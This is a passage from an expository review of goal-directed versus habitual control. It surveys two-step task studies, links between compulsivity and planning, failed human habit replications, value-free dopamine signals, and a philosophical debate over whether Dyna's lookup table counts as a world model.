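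On the first free choice, 13 of the 18 participants pressed the better button. A purely model-free learner would have had no basis for choosing, since no press had yet earned anything. This result is somewhat weak evidence on its own, because 18 people choosing at random would do at least as well almost 5% of the time. Gläscher and colleagues therefore checked whether each person's later choices reflected the sequence of transitions that person had seen in the first session. They refitted their learning model with 1,000 shuffled versions of the sequence, and 99.6% of these explained the choices less well than the real one.

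A hybrid learner again fit the data best, with a planning weight that began at 0.63 and halved about every eight trials. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes this decline as rather steep. People seem to have planned when they had nothing else to rely on, then used stored values as rewards came in.

Gläscher and colleagues also looked for a signal that could train a world model. This signal, the state prediction error, measures how unexpected a new state is, regardless of its value. Someone who gives a state a probability of 0.3 and arrives there has an error of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Activity in parts of the parietal and lateral prefrontal cortex followed this error, while the ventral striatum followed the reward prediction error and showed no sign of the state error. This is compatible with what Daw and colleagues found a year later, because the brain can learn where actions lead in one region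 and use that knowledge in the reward predictions it makes in another.

A successor representation could also have produced good first choices here, and it could pass the two-step task, where only the rewards change. Both experiments are good evidence that people store and use the structure of a task, but weaker evidence that they search forward through it when they choose.

### Distraction and compulsive behaviour

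If planning takes mental effort, people should plan less when distracted. *The Curse of Planning* reports that people relied more on model-free learning when they had to do a demanding second task at the same time. However, *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training* (Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2015) found in two studies that distraction did not impair planning in people who had already practised the two-step task. Planning can apparently become easy with practice, so effort does not reliably distinguish the two kinds of control.

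Psychiatrists took up the task because compulsive behaviour looks like habit out of control. Gillan, Kosinski and colleagues (2016), in *Characterizing a psychiatric symptom dimension related to deficits in goal-directed control*, gave it to 548 people online, along with questionnaires about their mental health. The planning effect was 14% smaller for each standard deviation higher that people scored on symptoms of obsessive-compulsive disorder. This result only just reached significance (p = 0.049), so the researchers repeated the study with 1,413 new people. They found the same link, and weaker planning was also associated with symptoms of eating disorders, impulsivity and alcohol addiction, but not with depression, anxiety or apathy. When they sorted the 209 questionnaire items into three broad dimensions, only "compulsive behavior and intrusive thought" was associated with weaker planning,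 with a 17% smaller effect per standard deviation.

*Comparison of the Association Between Goal-Directed Planning and Self-reported Compulsivity* examined 285 patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, generalised anxiety disorder or both. Those who reported more compulsivity showed weaker planning whatever their diagnosis, and planning was more closely related to compulsivity than to diagnosis.

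Compulsive people's low planning scores could come from either stronger habits or a poor world model. In *Model-Based Planning Deficits in Compulsivity Are Linked to Faulty Neural Representations*, Seow, Benoit and colleagues (2021) recorded brain waves from 192 people during the task to see how they responded to unexpected transitions. They linked compulsivity to a faulty internal model of the task's structure. This could lower planning scores because people must notice that a transition is rare before they can plan around it.

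### Model-free learners that look like planners

Researchers often change details of the task that affect the analysis of repeated choices. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, simulated a purely model-free learner in a version where the pink options always paid off 80% of the time and the blue options 20%, and the learner showed the interaction that is supposed to reveal planning.

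The learner did so because it soon came to prefer A, which usually leads to pink. Of the trials on which it chose A, 56% were wins after a common transition and 24% were losses after a rare one. A planner repeats its choice in both cases. The learner repeated A because it already preferred A, but in the analysis it appeared to be responding to the transition. When it chose B, 80% of the trials were either losses after a common transition or wins after a rare one. A planner switches in those cases, and the learner tended to switch away from B anyway.

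Feher da Silva and Hare removed the false interaction by adding two variables to the analysis, one for the first choice and one for the pair that followed. The problem is less of a concern for the original experiment, in which the chances of winning drifted around 50%. Simulated model-free learners showed only the effect of reward under those conditions.

A planner's pattern can shift too. Suppose all four options pay off 80% of the time and the learning rate is 0.2. A win then raises a pair's value by only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, whereas a loss lowers it by 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A loss pushes the planner strongly towards switching after a common transition and equally strongly towards staying after a rare one. Wins have the opposite effects, but they are much weaker. Overall, the planner repeats its choice less often after common transitions than after rare ones, an effect that appears in neither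 standard pattern. Feher da Silva and Hare recommend simulating both kinds of learner on the exact version of a task before running it.

Learned rules that might look like planning in rats are harder to detect. In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) simulated a model-free learner that uses the end of the last trial (a win or a loss, in pink or in blue) as a cue and stores separate values for A and B after each cue. Even the corrected analysis misclassifies this learner as a planner. Another of their simulated learners infers which pair is currently the good one and has a fixed response to each conclusion.

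These strategies are a serious concern in experiments on animals that practise for months, particularly since they earned more reward than ordinary model-free learning in Akam and colleagues' simulations of a simplified version of the task. They are less plausible in people who know the structure in advance and play only 201 trials, and Akam and colleagues consider the evidence strong that instructed people use model-based strategies. But they suggest that learned rules like these may play a part when planning seems to become automatic with practice, which could also explain the result on distraction. Such rules could not explain the first free choices in Gläscher's experiment, because people had not yet had a chance to learn a rule from rewards.

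### Planners with the wrong model

Researchers could also make the opposite mistake, because planners who misunderstand the task may look partly model-free. Feher da Silva and Hare began to suspect this while studying habits with their own two-step task. According to their essay *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, some participants reacted negatively to rewards, which neither kind of learning could explain. They concluded that participants had misunderstood the instructions, and replaced the abstract symbols and percentages with a story that gave a physical reason for the rare transitions.

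In one version of the task the player travelled by magic carpet, and in another by spaceship. Feher da Silva and Hare's 2018 poster reports 21 participants for the carpet and 24 for the spaceship. They had expected less confusion, but the signs of model-free learning also disappeared. *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, their 2020 paper, concludes that people given detailed instructions make mainly model-based choices, with little if any simple model-free influence.

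Hare and Feher da Silva used simulations to show that planners with inaccurate models of the task can appear to be hybrids of the two systems, and they found evidence that many real participants do misunderstand the task. Suppose a player knows which pair each character usually leads to, but also believes that some characters are luckier than others. When this player wins after a rare transition from A to the blue pair, the win counts in favour of B, which usually leads to that pair, but it also counts as evidence that A is lucky. Across many trials, the player shows both an interaction between reward and transition and a main effect of reward, although every choice comes from a prediction.

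This is the most damaging objection to the 61% figure, because it undermines the evidence for model-free learning without weakening the evidence for planning. It does not prove that people lack a model-free system, since the two story groups were small and a vivid explanation of how the carpets fly may encourage people to plan as well as correct their misunderstandings of the task. But the size of the model-free effect clearly depends on how people understand the task, so it can't be a fixed property of the human mind.

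### A task where planning earns nothing

Players also had little reason to plan. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016) simulated hybrid learners with planning weights from 0 to 1 on 1,000 sets of drifting rewards. More planning did not earn more reward at any learning rate or level of randomness tested. Akam and colleagues found the same after tuning each learner to perform as well as possible. The model-free learner won on 55.8% of trials and the planner on 55.7%. A learner that made its first choice at random did not do significantly worse than either.

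Suppose, for example, that the best pink option currently wins 60% of the time and the best blue option 50%. A player who knows this will win 57% of the time after choosing A and 53% after choosing B. The rare transitions reduce the difference from 10 percentage points to 4, and the player has to learn it from single wins and losses while it drifts. In the simplified version that Akam and colleagues simulated, which has more reliable transitions and a larger gap between good and bad options, the planner won on 64.9% of trials and the model-free learner on 59.4%.

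Kool and colleagues point out that the original task can still measure the balance between the two kinds of control, because model-free and model-based learners behave differently even though they earn the same. But it cannot show how much people plan when planning earns them more. When Kool and colleagues built a version in which planning did earn more, people planned more without being prompted, as we would expect if the balance responds to payoffs.

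### How stable is one person's score?

Clinical studies treat the planning score as a stable trait. Shahar, Hauser and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates in the two-stage decision task*, tested this with 554 people aged 14 to 24 who took the task twice, typically about a year and a half apart. The planning weight from the standard hybrid model had a correlation of about 0.2 between the two occasions, whereas a perfectly stable score would have a correlation of 1.

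Some of the change may be real, since the participants were growing up, but much of it is noise. The planning effect is a difference between differences, calculated from four kinds of trial, two of which are less common because they involve rare transitions. Shahar and colleagues estimate that a person needs to play about 350 trials for a reasonably reliable score. Of the 31 earlier studies they found that used the task in the same way, 25 had 201 trials or fewer.

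Response times make the measure of planning considerably more reliable. People who plan tend to reach the better pair of options by a common transition. The options in that pair usually differ more in value, which makes choosing easier, so planners respond faster after common transitions than after rare ones. When Shahar and colleagues combined this difference in speed with the choices, the correlation between the two occasions rose to 0.75.

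The group result of Daw and colleagues stands even if individual scores are unreliable, because random errors in 17 people's scores would not create an interaction in their average. Unreliable scores do make it hard to compare patients with healthy people. In simulations with 200 trials per person, comparing two groups of 100 that differed by a medium-sized amount gave a significant result only 11% of the time, so the online studies of compulsivity needed their hundreds of participants.

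### Trying to train habits into people

Habits are unlikely to form in two hundred trials with constantly changing rewards, and Daw and colleagues saw no drift towards habit during their sessions. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues took a more direct approach, repeating Adams's overtraining experiment with people, and reported that it worked. Their 31 volunteers pressed keys for two snacks and then ate one of them until they no longer wanted it. Those with one day of practice then pressed less for that snack, while those with three days of practice kept pressing for it.

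de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried five times to produce such an effect:

| Task | People | Practice compared |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing pedals to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal |
| Pressing pedals to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Pressing keys to win coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal |
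| Pressing keys for snacks, New York | 64 | 1 or 3 days |
| Pressing keys for snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | 1 or 3 days |

None of the five experiments showed that longer practice made people less flexible. In the shock experiment, the researchers disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and told people they had done so. Responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74%, compared with 2% for the wrist that was still connected, and the amount of practice made no reliable difference. The noise experiment came closest to an effect (p = 0.062), but the people with the most practice adjusted as well as those with the least. The two snack experiments copied Tricomi's procedure as closely as possible. In the New York experiment, the three-day group pressed 8,642 times on average and the one-day group 1,897 times, yet both groups cut back on the snack they had just eaten their fill of.

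These failures also affect how to interpret the clinical work. De Wit and colleagues point out that if practice does not change the test results, a compulsive person who fails the tests is more likely to have weak goal-directed control than strong habits.

Two later attempts to replicate the snack experiment, led by Pool and by Gera, also found no effect of training. But in both studies, most participants had not adjusted to the devaluation even after a single day of training. Both teams concluded that the task creates habits so quickly that more practice has no further effect. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) suggests a simpler explanation, that many of these participants still wanted the food. They did not have to eat their winnings right away, and someone who is full now may still be happy to take a bag of M&Ms home.

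To find out, they replaced snacks with money, and made one of the two outcomes cost the player money in the test. About half of the 107 participants trained for one day and the rest for three. The amount of training again made no difference, but this time most people in both groups adjusted. Those who didn't were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. When Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the data from the Pool and Gera experiments, they found that the less well the devaluation had worked on people, the more they kept pressing. This makes it hard to defend the idea that people had formed habits after one day of training. It does not rule out that they had formed habits and suppressed them, since the prospect of losing money is a good reason to stop and think.

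Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) used the other standard test of habit in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*. They changed the rules so that responding prevented the reward instead of producing it, but this test also failed to reveal habits.

Experimenters have had more success revealing habits in people by giving them less time to respond. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, people had to switch between two sets of learned responses. Those with extensive practice favoured the more practised set when they responded within about half a second to a second, but this bias had almost gone at two and a half to three seconds. Practice had therefore created a tendency that people could override given more time. Adams's rats, by contrast, acted out of habit even though they had no deadline for pressing the lever.

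## Are there really two separate systems?

The two-system view consists of three claims. The first is that some actions, called goal-directed, depend on the current value of their outcome, while others, called habits, do not. The second is that planning produces goal-directed actions and model-free learning produces habits. The third is that each algorithm has its own brain circuit. The evidence for two kinds of behaviour is good, at least in rats, but it is mixed for two algorithms and weak for separate circuits.

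Devaluation tests measure behaviour but can't identify the algorithm behind it, because several algorithms can pass or fail them. The two-step task was meant to distinguish model-free from model-based algorithms, but its results are ambiguous because subjects may misunderstand the task or learn rules for it. Lesions in rats can disrupt habits and goal-directed action separately, but this would show that the two algorithms are separate only if habits were model-free. Brain scans by Daw and colleagues showed signs of both algorithms in the same region, the ventral striatum.

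A more direct check is to give the same people a devaluation test and a task that measures their model-based and model-free learning. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* reports two such experiments. People who showed little planning while they learned were more likely to keep responding after devaluation, which suggests that planning underlies goal-directed action. There was no evidence of a separate link between model-free learning and habit, so equating those two remains unsupported.

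Laboratory tests of human habit may not all measure the same thing. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* compared six of them and found that most correlations between people's scores on different tests were near zero or negative. Unreliable scores could hide a real connection, as they may in the two-step task, but the result doesn't support the idea of a single habit system that some people use more than others.

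### Habits from repetition alone

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, revive an older idea, that an animal forms a habit simply by repeating an action in the same situation. Their model stores a habit strength, H, for each action in each situation and updates it after every choice:

Action taken: H ← H + α(1 − H)

Other actions in that situation: H ← H + α(0 − H)

Neither line contains a reward. Suppose an agent has turned left at the junction so often that H is almost 1 for left and almost 0 for right, and the food on the left then becomes worthless. The model-free agent eventually switched, but an agent that only repeats its past choices would never switch on its own, because every left turn strengthens the habit. If something else makes it turn right, four right turns at a learning rate of 0.2 lower H for left to 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41 and raise H for right to 0.59.

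In the full model, a goal-directed controller does this job. It learns the values of actions from reward, and the agent chooses by a weighted combination of these values and the habit strengths. Every action the agent takes strengthens a habit, even when the goal-directed controller chose it, so an action that the agent often plans eventually becomes habitual. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which action A was rewarded half the time and action B never was, until the reward probabilities swapped after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed controller soon valued B more highly, but the habit for A remained stronger until the agent had been choosing B consistently for some time.

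The model reproduces how habits grow with training and how they fail to respond to devaluation or to changes in the reward an action brings. It also explains why people and animals tend to repeat choices regardless of feedback. On this account, model-free learning and planning are both forms of goal-directed control, because both choose actions by their value. That would explain why brain activity related to the two overlaps.

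Repetition can't be the whole explanation, though. Adams's rats became insensitive to devaluation when they did about the same amount of pressing over more days, and in the model this effect would have to come from the weight on goal-directed control.

### A dopamine signal that teaches without value

The term 1 − H in the update is an *action prediction error*, which measures how unexpected an action was in its situation. If a mouse turns left after a certain sound half the time, a left turn produces an error of 0.5. Once it turns left nine times in ten, the error falls to 0.1.

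*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) reports a dopamine signal that behaves in this way. Mice heard a burst of tones and went to one port if the tones were mostly low and another if they were mostly high, with water as the reward. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part, rose when a mouse turned towards the side opposite the recorded hemisphere. It did not respond significantly to rewards larger or smaller than expected.

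The response to the movement shrank as the mice learned the task, and changes in speed or turning angle explained little of the decline. It was also smaller when a mouse had just made the same choice after the same sound. When the experimenters replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the same movement produced a larger response. In these comparisons, dopamine in the ventral striatum changed in the opposite direction, as a reward prediction error should.

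Greenstreet and colleagues then triggered dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as mice made their choices. Over the session, the mice increasingly chose the side paired with the stimulation, although the stimulation did not affect their choice on the same trial. They showed no preference for places where they received it. The signal therefore seems to strengthen the link between a sound and a movement without making anything attractive.

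A simulated learner that used only action prediction errors stayed at chance because it kept repeating its own random choices. A learner that used both these errors and reward learned faster than one that used reward alone. In mice, removing the dopamine supply to the tail of the striatum impaired learning. Silencing neurons there had no significant effect early in training, but the effect grew once the mice were getting more than about 65% of trials right. These results fit an account in which mice first learn the right response from reward and then maintain it through repetition.

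These experiments are the best evidence so far that a brain can learn by repetition without value. It is less certain whether the signal produces habits in the sense used in the rat experiments, because the study tested the teaching signal and not whether the mice's choices survived devaluation. The tail also lies behind the region that Yin and colleagues damaged to prevent habits. Greenstreet and colleagues did find dopamine responses to reward in the part of the dorsolateral striatum just in front of the tail.

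Other dopamine signals also cross the proposed boundary between systems. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, measured dopamine release while rats learned that one neutral cue followed another, and later that a cue led to reward. Release in both the dorsomedial striatum and the nucleus accumbens (part of the ventral striatum) tracked errors in both kinds of prediction. Each region therefore receives signals that could train both a world model and stored values.

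### Working memory and repetition in people

Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, asks whether people need stored values to learn from reward in simple tasks. She reanalysed seven datasets with 594 participants. In the main task, a person sees a picture, presses one of three keys and learns whether the press was correct. People learn the correct keys for two to six pictures at a time. They can keep two answers in working memory, the small store that holds information in use, but six strain it, so a slower learning process should have more influence when there are more pictures to learn.

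Collins used people's mistakes to identify that slower process. Suppose the correct key for a picture is 2, and someone has wrongly pressed key 1 three times and key 3 once. A model-free learner will have lowered the value of key 1 more than that of key 3, so its next mistake is more likely to be key 3, whereas a learner that only repeats its past choices is more likely to press key 1 again.

People avoided their earlier mistakes when there were few pictures, but with six they no longer did so in four of the five datasets that included sets of six. In two datasets, people who had many pictures to remember tended, late in learning, to repeat the mistakes they had already made more often. Collins could not reproduce this pattern by combining working memory with a model-free learner. The best-fitting model combined working memory with a slow process that treated "incorrect" exactly like "correct",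 strengthening whichever key the person had pressed. The slow process updates that key in the same way as in *Habits without Values*.

Such a process is useless alone, but in a simulated choice between two options it learned well when a simple memory of recent rewards guided half the choices. The memory led the agent to choose the better option more often, and this repetition formed a habit that looked much like a model-free learner's policy. Researchers who fit only model-free learning models to such choices could easily mistake the habit for model-free learning.

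The result held in a version where feedback was sometimes misleading, though that version had only 34 participants. But both versions consist of single choices, with no sequence of states to plan through, and each picture appears only 10 to 15 times, which gives a slow value learner little time to affect choices. Collins also found that a model with all three processes could reproduce the mistakes, and does not rule that model out, although it fit less well overall.

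An analysis of another human task also suggests a role for memory. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* examined programs that AI had produced to predict people's choices among four options worth 1 to 100 points. Closer analysis showed that the best programs could simply replace the chosen option's old value with the latest reward, although they had seemed to adjust it gradually, as model-free learning does. Rewards also raised the values of options the person had not chosen, which the standard model-free update never does.

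### Habits as planned sequences

In *Habits, action sequences and reinforcement learning*, Dezfouli and Balleine reject model-free learning as an explanation of habit for a different reason. A model-free learner should lower the value of an action that stops producing reward, yet habitual rats are slow to respond to such changes. They propose that practice joins actions into sequences, and that a planner chooses a whole sequence as it would choose a single action. For example, someone tying their shoes decides to tie them and then makes the loops without deciding on each one.

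*Actions, Action Sequences and Habits* contrasts this hierarchy with the usual "flat" arrangement, in which the two kinds of control operate at the same level. In a hierarchy, the planner evaluates the sequence as a unit rather than step by step. If an outcome within the sequence loses its value, the planner may not account for this, and the animal's behaviour looks habitual.

*Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (Morris and Cushman, 2019) shows that action sequences can also explain the model-free pattern in the two-step task. Suppose a player decides in advance to choose A and then the left-hand option. The blue pair appears, which is unlikely after A, but the player presses left anyway and wins a coin. If the player remembers only that the sequence ended with a coin, "A, then left" becomes more attractive, and the player tends to choose A again. A model-free learner would also repeat A,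 but this player has a world model and uses it to choose the sequence.

This explanation requires the player to think of the task as having just two endings, a coin or nothing. Morris and Cushman therefore changed the rewards to amounts between −5 and 5. A player who still defined the endings by their rewards would have to track 11 endings and 44 probabilities. It is far simpler to remember each ending by the choices that led to it. A simulated planner that did this no longer looked model-free, even if it used sequences.

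In both their experiments, people showed signs of planned sequences as well as model-free control of single actions. So people do seem to use planned sequences, but these do not account for everything that looks model-free. However, the new rewards do not rule out every other explanation. A planner with a wrong model of the task could still look partly model-free, and so could someone who simply remembers the last result.

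*Hierarchical Action Control* develops the idea into a division of labour between two memories. One stores how to carry out actions and sequences, and the other is used to evaluate them, including their costs. Both contribute to every choice, so they don't compete for control.

### Neither algorithm is a single process

Collins and Cockburn (2020), in *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning*, argue that the problem begins with treating each algorithm as one indivisible process. To plan, an agent needs a model of where its actions lead, an up-to-date goal and a way to search for a path to it. The search may also require working memory and attention. An animal can fail a devaluation test because it uses the wrong model, doesn't update its goal or makes a mistake in the search. Any of these failures will look like model-free control if that is the only alternative researchers consider.

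This limits what we can learn when a drug, a distraction or a psychiatric symptom lowers someone's planning score. The effect could come from any part of the planning process. Compulsivity, for example, has been linked to a faulty world model. Researchers have linked other mental abilities to planning more often than to model-free learning. Collins and Cockburn suggest that this may partly be because so many abilities depend on attention.

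Some processes serve both algorithms. Either kind of agent has to work out what situation it is in, judge how rewarding something like a slice of apple is, and sometimes explore. Recognising a situation can by itself have a large effect on behaviour. An animal that stops responding because the rewards stop can often resume very quickly when they return. An agent with only one stored value for responding would have to relearn it, whereas an agent that recognised the old situation could reuse the value it had stored for that situation.

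Working memory can also distort measurements of model-free learning. In *What do reinforcement learning models measure?*, Eckstein, Wilbrecht and Collins (2021) describe an example in which 187 people of different ages learned the correct responses to sets of pictures. When they fitted a standard model-free learner to the choices, the learning rate rose with age for sets of five pictures but did not change with age for sets of three. A model that included working memory explained the difference, because people had relied mostly on memory in the smaller sets. They stress that when an algorithm fits someone's choices well, it shows only that the person could have used it, since many other algorithms would fit equally well.

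One way around this problem is to let a flexible model learn the pattern of choices from the data. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) trained very small neural networks to predict people's and animals' choices in six tasks, including several versions of the two-step task. Each network had a few units that carried information from one trial to the next. Networks with one to four of these units outperformed more than 30 established models, including model-free learners and planners, at predicting animals' choices. In the original human two-step task, with data from 1,961 people, networks with two to four units also predicted choices better than established models that carried forward the same number of quantities.

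The networks revealed a strategy in rats and mice that none of the established models contained. In some animals, a reward after a rare transition moved them towards indifference between the two choices instead of towards either one. Animals that showed this effect more strongly tended to do better at the task (correlation of 0.62).

The networks' predictions were sometimes only slightly better than those of the models they beat, and the networks had many more adjustable parameters. But Ji-An and colleagues scored every model on trials it had not been fitted to, so flexibility alone does not explain the advantage. Where a one-unit network sufficed, one running quantity was enough to predict the animal's choices. Several brain processes could contribute to that quantity, so the result doesn't imply that the animal has only one system.

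### One principle that produces two policies

Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, try to explain why an agent would have two kinds of control in the first place. They start from the idea that an agent copes better with new tasks if it can describe its useful behaviour briefly. Their agent has a control policy, π, which chooses its actions, and a simpler default policy, π₀, which summarises what the control policy usually does. It learns to make the following quantity as large as possible:

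E[R] − λ[L(π₀) + L(π|π₀)]

E[R] is the agent's expected total reward. L(π₀) is the length of the default policy's description, and L(π|π₀) is the extra information needed to describe the control policy to someone who already knows the default. λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty for longer descriptions.

Suppose that after long practice at the junction the default policy gives left a probability of 0.9 and right a probability of 0.1. Given that default, describing a control policy that always goes left takes log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits, and describing one that always goes right takes log₂(1/0.1), or 3.32 bits. The default's own length is the same in both cases, so we can leave it out. The food on the left has become worthless, and the water on the right is worth 4. With λ, the weight on description length, set to 1, going right scores 4 − 3.32 = 0.68 and going left scores 0 − 0.15 = −0.15,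 so the agent does better to go right. With λ = 2, the scores are −2.64 and −0.30, so it does better to keep going left to the worthless food. The same agent can therefore seem goal-directed or habitual, depending on how much reward is at stake and how large the penalty is for departing from its default.

Moskovitz and colleagues built the two policies as neural networks that received the same information. Random noise in the default network favoured a simple policy. They trained the agent to go to whichever of two places a cue indicated, and the cue indicated one place more often than the other. The default network learned to ignore the cue. When the researchers removed the control network, the agent always went to the more frequent destination, much as people with damage to the prefrontal cortex tend to fall back on familiar routes. In a simulated Stroop task, where the agent had to either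 read a colour word or name the colour of its letters, the default network always read the word, which was the more practised response.

Moskovitz and colleagues derive both patterns from one objective, but their agent still contains two networks. The default network is more like a habit of repetition than model-free learning, because it is trained to summarise the control policy's actions, not to estimate rewards. So the theory supports a division between simple and flexible control, but it doesn't support the usual view that the first is model-free and the second model-based.

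*A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* (Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues, 2024) removes a different part of the two-system view, the central unit that decides which system is in charge. In its model, habits and goals both add support for the available options over time until the person chooses. *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction* goes further by using a single learner, with which it simulates devaluation tests after 1 to 40 training sessions.

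### What could settle the dispute

The two algorithms could be useful even if no brain runs either of them exactly. Morris and Cushman treat them as opposite ends of a spectrum. The boundary is blurred, since even Q-learning uses the value of the next state, but the extremes are clearly different. Collins and Cockburn also accept the algorithms as a high-level theory of what information an agent uses. This defence works well for choices based on value, but less well for habits if they come from repetition. An agent that only repeats its past actions has no value estimates, so it doesn't fit anywhere on the spectrum.

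Most experiments can't separate the effects of repetition from those of stored value, because people naturally repeat the action that brings the largest reward. An experiment could separate them by making people practise one action often for a small reward and another rarely for a large one. If people later had to respond too quickly to plan, model-free learning would lead them to favour the action with the larger reward, while a habit of repetition would lead them to favour the more practised one.

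Results from the two-step task would favour a mixture over a single system if they showed a double dissociation, with one treatment removing only the signs of model-free learning and another only the signs of planning. If a single adjustable setting such as λ produced both patterns, any treatment that weakened one should strengthen the other. Response times could also help show whether people switch between two controllers or combine the two influences in every choice, as Zhang and colleagues propose. When habit and goal conflict, switching should produce both fast habitual responses and slower planned ones, while combining should slow most responses.

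The mouse experiments come closest to a double dissociation. Stimulating dopamine in the tail of the striatum changed which way mice turned after a sound, but not when they chose freely without one. Stimulating it in the ventral striatum changed their free choices, but not their turns after a sound. This suggests two separate ways of learning, one from repetition and one from reward, but it doesn't separate model-free learning from planning, because both involve learning from reward.

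## When does an agent count as using a model, and does it then act for reasons?

The experiments on rats and people rely on a distinction between world models and other stored information. But a table of action values also carries information about the world, since its numbers depend on where the food is, so it is not obvious what makes a representation a model. Philosophers usually answer that a model has the right structure, much as a map does. In *Cognitive Models Are Distinguished by Content, Not Format* (2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin argues instead that a model represents the right things, an answer suggested by recent work in artificial intelligence.

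### Models as maps

On a map of Europe, each dot stands for a city, and the distances between the dots match the distances between the cities. A traveller can use the map to plan a journey from Paris to Berlin without having been to either. Tolman's term "cognitive map" suggests that a rat's brain contains something similar. Philosophers call anything that works this way a structural representation. Morgan (2013) explains that supporters of the idea think structural representations count as representations because they function as internal models of something outside.

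Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, spells out what the match requires. A *vehicle* is whatever carries the content, such as a dot on a map, a pattern of firing in a brain or an entry in a computer's memory. Let V be a relation between vehicles and H a relation between things in the world. The two structures match if some function f assigns a thing to each vehicle in such a way that, for any two vehicles v₁ and v₂,

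V(v₁, v₂) if and only if H(f(v₁), f(v₂))

On a map, V might be "is two centimetres from" and H "is two hundred kilometres from". Some match of this kind is easy to find almost anywhere, so supporters add that the system must use the match to do its job. Artiga describes a test for use in which someone weakens the match and changes nothing else. If the system then does its job less well, it was probably using the match.

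Some crickets have a hearing cell that switches on in response to a bat's ultrasound. Suppose the cell fires 50 times as fast when on as when off, and an injection raises the ratio to 100. As long as the cell still switches on for ultrasound and off for silence, the cricket will escape bats as well as before. The cricket therefore uses the cell's two states but not the relation between their firing rates. A traveller reading a map does use the relations between its dots, and would get lost if the dots were moved.

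The structural view fits the rat's hippocampus better. Its place cells fire when the rat is in particular places, and cells for nearby places tend to activate one another, although neighbouring cells do not stand for neighbouring places. Before a run, place cells sometimes fire in the order the rat will pass the places they stand for. If rats choose the shortest route by comparing these sequences, as Artiga supposes for the sake of argument, they use a match between brain activity and the layout of the maze.

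### Dyna's lookup table

Butlin's counterexample is Dyna, a design that trains on steps simulated with its own world model. The basic version stores that model in a lookup table, and Butlin argues that this table is a model without the structural match.

A world with four states is enough to show why. An agent starts in state 1, and the trip ends when it reaches state 4. Going there from state 2 brings food worth 10, and going there from state 3 brings water worth 4. No other step brings a reward. The table below lists what Dyna's model would contain, together with the values that a model-free agent would store after long practice with a discount factor of 0.9:

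| State | Action | Model: next state | Model: reward | Stored value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| 1 | Right | 3 | 0 | 7.29 |
| 2 | Left | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | Right | 1 | 0 | 8.1 |
| 3 | Left | 1 | 0 | 8.1 |
| 3 | Right | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The table resembles a list of train connections, which gives a passenger the same information as a map of the network without having the network's shape. If the table matched this world as a map does, some relation between its rows, most obviously being next to each other, would hold exactly when one state leads to another. But the rows for states 2 and 3 are next to each other although no action leads from either state to the other, and the rows for states 1 and 3 are apart although a single step connects them. In a world this small, someone could rearrange the rows until neighbours matched, but that would make no difference to the agent,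 because the program finds each row by its label.

Dyna can still use this table as it would a world model, to rehearse trips it has not taken and to work out the effects of a change before encountering them. If the table is a model even though it lacks the structural match, the match can't be what makes something a model.

### Could the table have the right structure after all?

A defender of the structural view could reply that what matters is how the program uses the table, not how the table is laid out. The row for going left in state 1 contains the label 2, which is also the label of two other rows. "Contains the label of" is a relation between entries in the table, and it holds exactly when one state leads to another. Dyna also relies on this relation, since in a simulated step from state 1 to state 2 the program reads the label 2 and then fetches the highest value stored for state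 2. Artiga's test gives the same result, because if someone changed the 2 in the top row to a 3, the agent's simulated trips from state 1 would never reach the food.

This reply is correct, but it makes the structural view far less selective. The sentences "state 1 leads to state 2" and "state 2 leads to state 4" match the world in the same way, since they share a name wherever the states connect. A map would then have nothing that a description lacks. Artiga warns that definitions this loose may admit any computational structure, and gives the example of a bee that has learned to associate yellow with nectar. Few people would call this single association a model, yet the link between two states of the bee's brain matches a link between colour and food, and the bee finds more food when the link in the world is reliable.

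Under this reply, the model-free agent's stored values also qualify. One value is greater than another exactly when its action is better, and the agent uses this relation whenever it picks the highest value. Scrambling their order would ruin its choices. By one stricter standard that Artiga considers, the values do better than Dyna's model. The psychologist Randy Gallistel distinguishes rich structures, on which a system performs many different operations, from impoverished ones. The numbers on football shirts are impoverished, because people only check whether two are the same. Dyna uses state labels in the same way, but it compares, multiplies and subtracts values.

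A defender could still require a model to match how states lead to one another, not just how actions rank. That would separate the two parts of the table correctly, but it would do so by what they represent, which is Butlin's own view.

Format matters for other reasons, such as how much an agent has to correct when one thing changes. Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo, in *The Formats of Cognitive Representation*, define format by the values each vehicle can take and by how a change in one vehicle limits the others. They discuss female baboons, which keep track of each other's rank both within and between families. If a baboon's brain stores the ranks in something like a family tree, moving one animal changes her relation to all the others at once. If it stores a list of separate facts about pairs, it has to correct every affected pair. Dyna's table works like the list. If a door closed and no action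 could reach state 2, the agent would have to correct every row that leads there.

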